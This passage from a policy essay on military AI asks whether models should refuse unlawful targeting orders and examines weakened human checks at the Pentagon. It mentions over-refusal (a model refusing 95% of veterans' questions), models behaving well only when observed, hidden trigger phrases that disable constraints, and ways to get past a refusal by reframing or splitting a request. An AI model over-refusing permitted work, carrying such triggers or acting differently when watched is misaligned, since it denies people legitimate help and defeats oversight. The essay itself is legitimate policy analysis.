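The comparison with soldiers is weakest when it comes to what each knows about the situation. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners can usually see the prisoners, but a model may have only coordinates and a paragraph of text. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* that the chatbot on GenAI.mil called an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey". The model applied the law to the facts in the prompt, so someone who wanted a different answer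 could have described the survivors as fighters returning to the attack. An officer could also split an unlawful job into harmless-looking requests, or ask another model.

Soldiers also have reason to disobey only in clear cases, because disobeying a lawful order can end a career and obeying a plainly criminal one can lead to prison. A model faces no such penalties, and only its developer's choices determine how often it refuses. That is how GPT-5.2 could refuse 95% of the veterans' questions. No soldier could disobey at that rate and stay in the army. A soldier who refuses an order can also report it as a witness, as Maurer advises. A model's refusal normally goes no further than the conversation, unless someone has arranged for a person to review it.

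Amodei's argument is stronger for orders that take many people to carry out. Suppose an unlawful surveillance order needs 20 analysts, each with a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real analysts influence one another and fear the same superiors, so the true figure would be lower. But 20 copies of one model given the same prompt would mostly respond alike, so the chance of an objection might stay close to 10%. If one analyst can do the whole job using a model, there may be no second person to object. A developer can also remove the refusal from every copy in one round of training.

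A reliable refusal by the model becomes more valuable when there is no longer a human check, but a mistaken refusal would stop the work everywhere at once.

Other scholars accept the problem but question whether a law-following model would solve it, because the law may not cover what AI makes possible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at a machine's speed or scale, and that legal ideas such as intent don't transfer easily to software. For example, an analyst could study purchased location data from a few phones by hand, but a model can sort through data from millions. If buying and searching the data are both legal, a law-following model would carry out the search.

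It is also unclear whose reading of the law the model should follow. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could require law-following agents without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, but they list the question as an open problem. A model that adopted the administration's interpretation would be a poor check on the administration. One that used its own would give the company that trained it a say in what the law means, which raises the Pentagon's complaint about authority again. The Pentagon now has less independent legal advice because it has fired the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the law of armed conflict (The Intercept, 2026).

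More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Few of them disputed that the threat of lawsuits will deter the government's AI agents less than it deters human officials, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). That supports the proposal's account of the problem much more than its solution, because developers can't yet guarantee that a model follows any set of rules. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves mention models that behave well only when observed, and hidden phrases that could switch the legal constraints off.

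They are also surest about domestic powers such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons, where they want Congress to withhold money until an agency proves that its agents follow the law. Foreign targeting is harder, because whether a strike is lawful often depends on intelligence that the model can't check. A warning may work better there than a refusal. For example, the model could rank the targets but warn that the third one looks like a clinic. That would satisfy a clause about refusal rates and leave the decision to a person, provided the person read the warning and had time to act on it.

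### Whether the other checks work

A supporter of a permissive model can argue that people, rather than the model's refusals, should prevent harm. Commanders see more of the situation than a chatbot does, testers can find faults before anyone deploys the model, and investigators can find out what went wrong. If those checks work well, refusals add little. But most of the public evidence from the past two years suggests that the checks have weakened.

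Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output because it seems more objective than one's own judgement. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, Brennan Center, 2026) argues that combat makes this bias worse because commanders have to act quickly on incomplete information. Its main example is Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military says its analysts check AI-generated intelligence against other sources, but several media investigations found that they did so unevenly. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (Brennan Center, 2026) attributes this partly to immense pressure to approve targets fast. It also cites reports that the Pentagon used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran. An officer who had to approve 100 of those in an hour would have 36 seconds for each.

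Deferring to the machine would matter less if it were usually right. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding targets in images and other data. Its algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers were correct 84% of the time. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are weak evidence about the current system, but an officer who had trusted Maven over a soldier in 2024 would have made more mistakes.

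Chatbots can also flatter their users. A Princeton study from February 2026, described in Washington Technology, found that the default behaviour of a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An officer who already believes a building is a depot might get a fluent argument for striking it. A model trained to refuse as little as possible could flatter users more if the training also taught it not to disagree, though nobody appears to have tested that on a military model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told the Associated Press that the Pentagon has to train operators not to over-trust these tools.

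How much an officer may rely on them is also unsettled. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard a soldier must meet when a recommendation comes from AI. Without such a standard, an investigator would struggle to say whether 36 seconds was enough.

Refusals interrupt the habit of approving everything. But if most refusals are mistaken, officers will learn to work around them and will see a warranted one as just another software fault.

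Testing before deployment could reduce the burden on officers. But Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons, which was responsible for 268 systems, and ended its contractor support, according to Toh and Ayoub. They also describe a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from start-ups for the Pentagon. The review found that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools to check whether vendors followed its principles for responsible AI, and depended on the vendors to monitor themselves. Some contractors had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked.

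The Pentagon also made its wider staff cuts with little analysis of the effects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that at least three of 28 defence organisations facing cuts had not given Congress the required explanation, as Defense One (2026) reports. The department didn't plan to assess how the cuts affected productivity.

Directive 3000.09 provides for a senior review of autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed that review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that had changed. Congress has since required reports on any waivers. Neither the directive nor the reporting requirement directly covers a chatbot that gives advice on targets.

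The cuts to civilian protection are more relevant to targeting. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce harm to civilians. One idea, according to ProPublica, was to put specialists in preventing such harm on targeting teams. A specialist could object to a strike and would know far more than a model does. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, but had fully completed none by the end of September 2025. By then the department had stopped funding a database of civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the staff. The watchdog warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires.

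The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, a team of ten shrank to one person. The Army had also announced that it would make law-of-war training optional (The Intercept, 2025).

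Pentagon officials dispute part of this, arguing that some parts of the military still met the legal requirements and that commands had documented progress (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The under secretary for policy told the watchdog that reviews were under way, but rejected its recommendation to draft a plan to comply with the law. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm" (Army Times, 2026). Just Security mentions concerns about the watchdog's independence because its new head had ties to the Trump administration, but if anything, those ties make its criticism of the administration more credible.

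AI might replace some of the lost work. The reduced centre developed an assistant that cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. A defence official told The Intercept that another tool, built on Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". These uses are also an argument for fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss strikes can't help anyone work out who might die in one. But the 97% measures only speed, which doesn't make up for missing a school, and with so few specialists left, fewer people can check for such errors.

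Logs and investigations come after the harm. A log could record that the model recommended a building as a target, that it gave a warning, and that an officer approved the strike 36 seconds later. To learn from this, investigators would have to match the log with what happened on the ground, but the database that would have held the records of harm was abandoned. Central Command's chief told Congress in May 2026 that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm doesn't address the role of AI.

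Outsiders have even less information. Courts almost never examine the conduct of a war, and Toh and Ayoub think Congress often lacks the information and expertise to do so. The companies may not know much either. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.
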